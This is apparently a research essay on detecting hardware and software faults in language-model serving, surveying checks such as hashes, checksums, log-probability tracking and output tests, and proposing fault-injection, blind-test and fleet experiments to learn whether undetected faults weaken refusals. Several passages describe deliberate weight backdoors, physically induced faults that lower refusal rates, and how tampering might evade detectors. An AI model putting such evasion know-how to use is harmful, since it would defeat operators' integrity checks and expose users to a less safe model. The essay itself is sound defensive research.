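| 31% to 37% | 970 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 31% to 34% | 3,800 | 12,000 | 18,000 |
| 31% to 32% | 34,000 | 104,000 | 161,000 |

With the stricter threshold needed for a year of daily tests on 1,000 machines, each test takes only about five times as many runs as a single comparison. Detecting a rise of 12 points would still take 1.2 million agent runs a day across all the machines.

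An operator can considerably reduce the number of runs needed. If long testing has already established the reference rate, only the suspect machine needs new runs, and about 120 are enough for one comparison between rates of 31% and 43%. The operator can also give every machine a short test and repeat it only on the worst performers.

Choosing the right tasks could reduce the number of runs further. On the Slack tasks, the same fault raised attack success from 57% to 92%, a difference large enough to detect with about 20 runs on each machine. But the researchers knew to choose those tasks only because they had already run the whole benchmark, and another fault might affect other tasks.

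The runs also have to be independent. Ten repeats of 25 tasks are not equivalent to 250 different tasks, because repeating the 25 won't reveal a fault that affects none of them.

### Anthropic's three bugs

These problems combined in 2025 when software bugs degraded Claude, and an operator looking for a hardware fault would face them too.

The first of the three bugs began on 5 August, when some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for very long prompts. At first it affected 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine change on 29 August sent more traffic to those servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic deployed the routing fix on 4 September, 30 days after the bug appeared. The other two bugs began on 25 August and affected Google's TPU chips. One made the model produce unsuitable tokens, and the other could drop the most probable token.

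Before releasing such changes, Anthropic normally ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, and tried the changes on a small group of servers. It concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. User complaints didn't point clearly to a cause either, because each bug had different symptoms on different platforms. A user's follow-up messages usually went to the same server, so some users had repeated problems while others had none. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations.

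This kind of fault is very hard to find by testing the service as a whole, because the unaffected requests dilute its effect. Suppose, for illustration, that attack success on the misrouted requests had risen from 31% to 43%. With 0.8% of traffic misrouted, the overall rate would have risen by about 0.1 percentage points, and detecting that would take around 3.6 million runs on each side of the comparison. At the 16% peak, it would still take about 9,200 runs on each side. Testing the affected group of servers separately would take 250.

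Dilution affects replays less because they check individual replies. In early August, a random sample of about 370 Sonnet 4 requests would have had a 95% chance of including a misrouted one. Whether a replay would have flagged it depends on how much the other servers' token probabilities differed, which Anthropic doesn't report.

TOPLOC would probably have missed the dropped tokens, because it doesn't check how a server picks tokens. Token-DiFR does check this. In a simulation where the software ignored the model's scores for 1% of tokens, it detected the error in a Llama model with modest samples. For the large Qwen model, the average gap didn't reveal the subtler version of the error, so the researchers had to count only rare, large gaps. With 10,000 tokens, this count separated faulty from correct servers perfectly.

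The verifier also must not have the same fault as the system it checks. A replay on another TPU with the same compiler could have repeated the mistake, but Anthropic's test program for the bug gave correct results on ordinary processors.

Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. That should help most if it keeps the results for each type of server separate.

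### Fixed prompts that react to small changes

An operator can look for a few prompts whose answers change as soon as the model does, instead of testing many. *VerIDeep* (2018) introduced this idea as "sensitive samples". The model's owner adjusts ordinary inputs until the output depends as strongly as possible on the weights. The owner records the correct outputs, and later sends the same inputs to the running model to check that the outputs match.

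Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, measured how much sensitive inputs help detect changes to image classifiers. They altered the models in six ways, including bit flips, and compared five methods of making such inputs. The altered models changed their labels more often on these inputs than on ordinary images, by 6 to 42 percentage points depending on the method. Sensitive inputs are also easier to recognise than ordinary images, which makes them less useful against a dishonest provider, but not for detecting accidental faults.

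Some language model services return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which provide a simpler signal. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x", requested one token in reply and recorded the logarithms of the probabilities. These vary even when nothing is wrong with the service, so the method averages several replies from each of the two periods being compared. It then shuffles the replies between the periods many times to see how often chance alone would produce as large a difference.

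The researchers tested this method on 290 altered copies of five small models. It scored 0.915 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1, compared with 0.878 for a test of 100 algebra questions. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the advantage in accuracy is not firmly established. At GPT-4.1's prices, an hourly check would cost 14 cents a year with the letter "x" and $332 with the algebra questions.

The method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, or the removal of about 0.1% of the weights. It was worse at detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that makes much smaller changes. These results are encouraging for detecting altered weights, although 0.1% of an 8-billion-parameter model is still 8 million weights.

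Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 public services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. No provider confirmed any of them, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. Only 23% of the reachable services on one large marketplace returned probabilities.

For the rest, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use prompts on which two tokens are tied for first place. When only two tokens compete, the first has probability

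1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*T*)),

where *d* is its lead in score and *T* is the temperature, the setting for how random the choice is. With a tie, *d* is 0 and each token appears half the time. Suppose a small change in the weights gives the first token a lead of 0.01. At a temperature of 1, its probability rises only to 50.25%, which would take tens of thousands of samples or more to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, and a handful of samples is enough. If the first token had led by 1 from the start, it would appear every time before and after the change, so the prompt would reveal nothing.

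To find such prompts, the researchers send many random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that produce more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most services they tested. Monitoring then costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method that reads only tokens.

The same sensitivity makes the alarms hard to interpret, because a new GPU type or a software update can change the outcome of a tie as easily as a flipped bit can. Neither version of the method identifies the cause, and a reply to "x" doesn't show whether the model still refuses harmful requests. If a load balancer spreads the fixed prompts over a fleet, a faulty machine may answer too few of them to stand out. Operators should therefore send the prompts to each machine separately.

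### Output tests alongside hardware checks

Hardware checks are generally faster than safety tests and give more certain results about what they cover. Checking a hash requires no statistics, whereas a safety test might take hours to complete 250 agent runs, and the machine may serve users with the fault during that time.

Output tests are more useful than hardware checks when the hardware evidence is incomplete or false. To avoid detection, an intruder who forges a machine's error counts must also make its replies agree with a verifier running elsewhere.

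An operator could run the full safety tests only on machines that fail a check requiring less compute. Each hour, it could hash the weights on every machine and send each one fixed prompts, and it could also replay a sample of requests. A machine that fails any of these checks should stop serving users before the full tests begin. The operator should also save a copy of the machine's weights before reloading them, because reloading may repair the model and remove the only chance to measure whether the fault had made it less safe.

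## Experiments that would settle the question

No published study seems to report how often a fault both escapes detection and makes a language model less safe. Rubey and colleagues measured how damaged weights changed agents' behaviour, but did not test a detector. Tahmasivand and colleagues tested a detector, but measured only how the faults it missed affected perplexity, not refusals. Multiplying results from separate studies would not give the combined rate, because a fault's chance of escaping detection is not independent of its effect on safety.

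Huang and colleagues added checksums to selected matrix multiplications and found that this prevented 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss caused by faults, depending on the model and the task. Researchers need to make the same measurement for refusals and for how models handle planted instructions.

### The closest existing measurement

Many chat services put the same system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, before every user's message. The server can save computation by keeping one copy of the key-value cache for that prompt and reusing it for every request. A flipped bit in this copy can affect every user until the server discards the copy.

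Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, measured the harm from such flips. They gave the model Qwen3-8B a system prompt that made it a software company's support assistant and told it to decline medical questions. They then flipped one bit of one cached value, at 30 random places, and compared the model's replies before and after. Without a flip, the two sets of replies were identical, so every difference came from the flip. These are the results for the top mantissa bit:

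| Task | Correct replies that changed | Correct replies that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 13% | 0.29% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning | 64% | 3.8% |
| Trivia | 0.53% | 0.31% |
| Declining medical requests | 17% | 0.45% |

Only the last row is about safety behaviour, and its 0.45% is 12 of 2,670 replies. In all 12, the model began with the required refusal but then made a medical claim, for instance by linking a stiff neck to the user's pillow. A program that only looks for refusal phrases would have counted these replies as refusals.

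The 12 replies came from only two of the 89 medical requests, but from 11 of the 30 flips. No flip lowered the refusal rate by more than two requests, or 2.2 percentage points, so none would count as harmful with a margin of five points. Whether this experiment found any harmful faults therefore depends on the margin chosen.

Counting changed replies would have greatly exaggerated the damage. Changing which requests shared a batch altered 17% of the medical replies, as many as a flip did, but made none of them wrong.

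In every task, nearly all the harm fell on requests that the model sometimes got wrong even without a fault. Sampling 16 answers to each request identified these cases. In the trivia test, they made up 11% of the questions and accounted for all the harm. A safety test of clear-cut requests could therefore easily miss such a fault. Including many borderline requests would make the test more sensitive, but it would overstate the effect on ordinary traffic.

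An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026), describes a detector. The server hashes each cached block when it is complete and again before each reuse. If the hashes differ, the server discards the block and recomputes it. This check detected all 120 injected flips with no false alarms.

The 120 flips were separate from those the researchers scored for harm. But a hash almost never misses a changed bit, so the detector would very probably have caught all 11 flips that spoiled a medical refusal. A harmful error could still go undetected if a bit flipped between the check and the use, or if the GPU computed the block wrongly before the first hash.

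*BadEngram* (2026) similarly describes both a backdoor that changes six tensors (blocks of weights) in a model's files and a check of those files against a signed list of hashes. The check accepted the original model, rejected the altered one and identified exactly those six tensors. The check runs before the model loads, so it can't detect later changes.

### Which combinations have been tested

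In this table, "tested" means a published experiment tried the detector on that kind of fault in a language model or in the chips that run one. "Partly tested" means the experiments used only small networks, simulated signals or rough substitutes for the fault. "Arithmetic checks" include matrix checksums, repeated calculations and fixed test texts.

| Fault source | ECC and error counters | Hashes | Arithmetic checks | Attestation | Power and emissions | Output tests |
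|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random memory flips | tested | tested | tested | partly tested | partly tested | partly tested |
| Faulty arithmetic | tested | untested | tested | untested | untested | partly tested |
| Deliberate weight changes | partly tested | tested | tested | partly tested | partly tested | partly tested |
| Altered software | untested | untested | partly tested | partly tested | untested | tested |
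| Altered chip | untested | untested | untested | untested | partly tested | partly tested |

A detector marked "tested" may have failed its test. For example, memory error counts were unrelated to the arithmetic errors on ByteDance's defective GPUs. Some of the ten untested combinations are not worth testing, since a hash of the weights can't detect a chip that adds incorrectly.

Matrix checksums would be worth testing on a chip altered to include a malicious circuit. If the circuit makes a multiplication return a wrong result, a stored checksum might catch the error, unless the chip also falsifies the comparison.

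The evidence behind "partly tested" varies a good deal. For output tests on faulty arithmetic, it comes almost entirely from the noise experiments in *TensorCommitments* (2026), which reports 12% better detection of injected noise than TOPLOC. For arithmetic checks on altered software, it comes from *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026), which examined four silent faults that had reached real training runs. No single check caught all four, which is a good reason to run several detectors together in any new experiment. One fault was found only when an audit queried the software that runs the model about how it had handled each parameter. Another was found only by a self-check, which gave a reading of 1.739, compared with at most 0.052 in healthy runs.

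### Injecting faults with the detectors on

The most direct experiment would be to inject random faults into a model while ECC, weight hashes and matrix checksums are all active, then run safety tests on the model for each fault that all three miss. It could test the hypothesis that fewer than 1% of the missed faults worsen safety behaviour by more than five percentage points.

*Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* (Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues, 2026) provides a good template. The researchers injected 8,000 faults for each combination of model, question set and detector, and sorted them by whether the output changed and whether the detector raised an alarm. They compared ordinary checksums with a check that uses less computation and looks for impossibly large results. The second check was 99% as good as checksums at detecting faults in ordinary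 models, but only 55% as good in the part of a mixture-of-experts model that chooses which weights process each token. They counted any different token as a changed output. The new experiment would instead measure changes in safety behaviour.

The experiments would use an open model, such as the Qwen3.6-27B that Rubey and colleagues used, on a data-centre GPU with ECC. The fault injector should be able to corrupt weights, the key-value cache, arithmetic results and data on its way to memory. It should also produce faults that ordinary checksums miss, which *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) studies on an H100. The detectors should cover the cache as well as the weights. *SILK* (2026) proposes authentication tags for both, and reports that they added 0.41% to running time when a small model read its weights.

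ECC doesn't detect wrong values that a program writes to memory, so every memory fault injected this way would look like an escape. The experimenters would need either the manufacturer's error-injection tool or a reliable model of the error-correcting code to work out which flips ECC would have repaired or reported.

The outcome measure depends on how long a fault lasts. A wrong weight stays in place, so experimenters can run a whole safety test on the damaged copy and compare its refusal rate and attack success rate with those of a clean copy. A single wrong addition affects one reply, so they should inject many such faults and measure the share of refusals that become harmful answers. In both cases, they should use the same prompts, random numbers and batches with and without the fault, and record how many replies the server sends before a check raises an alarm.

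A single fault that repeatedly escapes all three detectors and worsens safety past the margin would prove that harmful escapes exist. If the experiment finds no such fault, the strength of the conclusion depends on how many escapes were tested.

### What zero harmful escapes would prove

If a fraction *p* of escapes is harmful, the chance that *n* independent escapes include no harmful one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the largest *p* that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

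*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

If none of 300 escapes is harmful, the true harmful fraction is below about 1%. If one is harmful, that limit rises to about 1.6%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% requires 3,000 escapes with none harmful, and lowering it to 0.01% requires 30,000.

Each escape counts as one trial, however many prompts the experimenters run on it. Yamamoto and Matsuura's 2,670 medical replies came from 30 flips. Even if all 30 had been harmless, the upper confidence limit on the share of harmful flips would have been about 10%. The researchers allowed for the dependence between replies from the same flip in their confidence intervals.

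The limit also assumes that the safety test detects every harmful fault. A test with 250 agent runs on each copy has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in attack success from 31% to 43%. For faults with that effect, 300 clean results give a limit of about 1.25%, or 3/(0.8 × 300). The test would miss smaller rises more often. Chance alone would also make seven or eight of 300 harmless escapes look significantly worse, so any escape that appears harmful needs a second, larger test before it counts as harmful.

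### Comparing simulated faults with real ones

Software can inject thousands of faults a day, but these may not resemble the faults that real hardware produces. Tung and colleagues found that fewer than 40% of corrupted values with flipped bits had only one flipped bit, whereas earlier reports on ordinary processors put the share at 72% to 98%. The errors also tended to repeat at regular intervals in memory, such as every eighth or sixteenth address. Faults in a GPU's control circuits often corrupted 20% to 75% of the output of the processor block that contained them. Flipping two bits in one random weight does not reproduce these patterns.

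Tung and colleagues propose a more realistic software fault injector. It picks the faulty part of the chip, then draws the type of error, the number of flipped bits and their spacing from frequencies measured in a simulation of permanent defects. These simulated frequencies also need checking against physical faults.

A second experiment would therefore repeat the first with physically induced errors. Its hypothesis is that simulated and physical faults escape detection, change replies and weaken safety equally often. Researchers have three main ways to produce the errors:

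- A neutron beam exposes a chip to many years' worth of natural particle strikes within hours. It can hit memory and arithmetic circuits alike, so the computer that keeps the records has to stay outside the beam.
- Reducing the voltage makes circuits switch more slowly, and some calculations then don't finish in time. The experimenters can raise the error rate gradually, but the errors will concentrate in the slowest circuits.
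- Chips that an operator has withdrawn because of wrong results have real defects. They are the most realistic source for arithmetic faults, but they are scarce and each behaves differently.

Tahmasivand and colleagues list tests with reduced voltage and Rowhammer as future work for their detector. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* already compares its software faults with those from a hardware injector, but only for one matrix size.

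Some evidence suggests that simulations can be accurate. In *FATCAT*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) used physically induced faults to make small language models on edge devices refuse less often, and report that the results often matched their simulations. They also corrupted a model that controls a robot arm. Of the corrupted copies, 59% produced invalid numbers and 33% produced erratic movements, compared with 47% and 35% in simulation. With only about 28 corrupted copies, these differences could be due to chance. The simulation also reproduced the effect of the devices' memory encryption, which turns a small error into 16 bytes of random data. A simulation that flipped single bits might have been much less accurate.

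With physical faults, the experimenters don't know when an undetected error has occurred, so they would have to repeat every calculation on a healthy machine, using software that gives identical results each time, and compare the internal values bit for bit. If the values differ and no alarm was raised, an error has escaped the hardware checks, and the safety tests can then measure its effect.

The experiment would measure the shares of faults that escape the checks, change a reply and worsen safety. With 300 faults from each source, a share near 20% would have an uncertainty of about 4.5 percentage points. A gap of ten points or more between physical and simulated faults would show that the simulation is misleading. Close agreement would justify using simulation for the much larger number of trials needed to study rare harmful escapes. If harmful escapes are as rare as one in 1,000, this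 experiment would be too small to compare them directly.

### A blind test against deliberate changes

Tests with random faults don't measure how well detectors work against someone who tries to evade them. In a blind test, one team would alter some copies of a model, and a second team would try to identify those copies using only hardware evidence (error counts, hashes, attestation reports and power readings), without seeing any of the model's replies.

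Suppose the test uses 120 copies of the model, 60 of them altered. For each altered copy, a coin toss decides whether the change weakens refusals or is harmless. The harmless changes should match the harmful ones in the number and position of flipped bits, because otherwise the searchers could use those differences to guess which changes are harmful. On some machines, the altering team should also falsify the host's logs. A neutral organisation runs the safety tests and keeps the list of alterations. It publishes a hash of the list before the search begins, so that nobody can change the list unnoticed.

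The searchers first say which copies were altered. If they find all 60 altered copies, the miss rate for alterations of this kind is below about 5%. If they flag none of the 60 clean copies, the false-alarm rate is also below about 5%. The organisation then tells them which copies were altered, and they say which of these have become less safe. Guessing would give about 30 correct answers out of 60, and would give 37 or more less than 5% of the time.

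The searchers will probably find most of the changes but do no better than guessing at which are harmful. That result would support using hardware checks to take machines out of service, but not to judge their safety. A score well above 37 would be more surprising and would mean that some hardware signal carries information about safety. The organisation can publish the scores and the general types of change without revealing which weights the first team altered.

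### Following a fleet in service

The last experiment would test whether devices whose records from ordinary operation show bursts of corrected errors, retired memory rows or failed diagnostics do worse on safety tests than similar devices without such records. An operator would pair devices by chip type, age, software and model version, and run the same tests on both. The people who score the replies should not know which device has the error record.

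Counting the devices that fall past the margin, and do so again in a repeat test, is better than comparing averages. Averages can hide a few badly degraded devices, so comparing them would probably show nothing. The operator can then run a failing device's model files on another device. If the problem stays with the first device, the hardware is the likely cause.

The tests have to run before anyone resets the device or reloads the model. They also have to include many devices with clean records, since a harmful fault that escaped the checks would leave no warning in those records. If 1.3 devices per thousand compute wrongly, as ByteDance's figures suggest, a random sample needs about 2,300 devices for a 95% chance of including at least one that does. Even then, the defect may not show during the test.

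If degraded devices turn up mainly among those with error records, operators can use the records to decide where to run safety tests. If they are equally common among devices with clean records, error counts don't help identify them. Finding no degraded device among 300 with error records would put the share of such devices that are degraded below about 1%.

### An illustrative fleet

The results of these experiments would be inputs to the formula for harmful escapes, which the table applies to an imaginary fleet of 10,000 GPUs. The figure of 45 arithmetic faults a year is based on ByteDance's rate of one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours of training. All the other inputs are invented.

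| Fault | Faults per year | Chance of escape | Chance that safety worsens, given escape | Harmful escapes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight in memory | 50 | 1% | 2% | 0.01 |
| Faulty arithmetic | 45 | 30% | 1% | 0.135 |
| Corrupted cache | 100 | 10% | 0.5% | 0.05 |
| Software fault | 5 | 50% | 5% | 0.125 |
| Total | 200 | | | 0.32 |

With these numbers, the fleet would have one harmful escape about every three years, and a company with a million GPUs would have 32 a year. Software faults account for almost as many of these escapes as arithmetic faults, despite being far less common, and one software fault can affect every machine that runs the same version.

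The injection experiment could narrow the uncertainty in the arithmetic row. Without safety data, any share of the escapes could be harmful, so there could be up to 13.5 harmful escapes a year. If the experiment tested 300 arithmetic escapes and found none harmful, the upper limit would fall to about one every seven years, assuming that the other two numbers are right and the safety test recognises every harmful fault.

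### Obstacles

A well-funded laboratory could afford the injection experiment. Testing 300 escapes with 250 agent runs each takes 75,000 runs, or 1,250 GPU-hours if each run needs one minute on one GPU. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 12,500 GPU-hours. Injecting the faults can itself be slow. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* reports about 1,750 GPU-hours for its main experiments, even though its models had at most 3.2 billion parameters and its tests often used a single question or passage. Summarising one passage required trillions of instructions. Beam time, defective chips and access to a working fleet are harder to get than GPU-hours.

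Secrecy about chip designs is a bigger problem for outsiders. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* notes that detailed simulators cover only old GPUs, because manufacturers don't disclose how the newest ones work inside. Tung and colleagues could simulate a current design because most of them work at NVIDIA. Even they used a reduced version of the chip and needed more than three million hours of simulation. Without details of the error-correcting code and the firmware, independent researchers can't be sure which faults the hardware would have reported. Manufacturers could help without publishing their designs by providing a documented way to inject errors.

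Only the operators can run the fleet study. ByteDance and Meta have published counts of faulty hardware, but not safety scores for the affected machines. A company has little reason to publish evidence that some of its customers used a less safe model. An outside institute could collect anonymous results from several companies and publish only the totals, which would make it harder to single out one provider.

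A list of faults that pass every detector and weaken refusals would help attackers. Researchers can publish the rate of such faults and give the details privately to the people who can fix the problem, but this doesn't guarantee a fix. In April 2026, Yamamoto and Matsuura sent their findings and a proposed patch to the maintainers of vLLM, the serving software they had tested. The maintainers declined the patch because they considered the threat implausible in current deployments.
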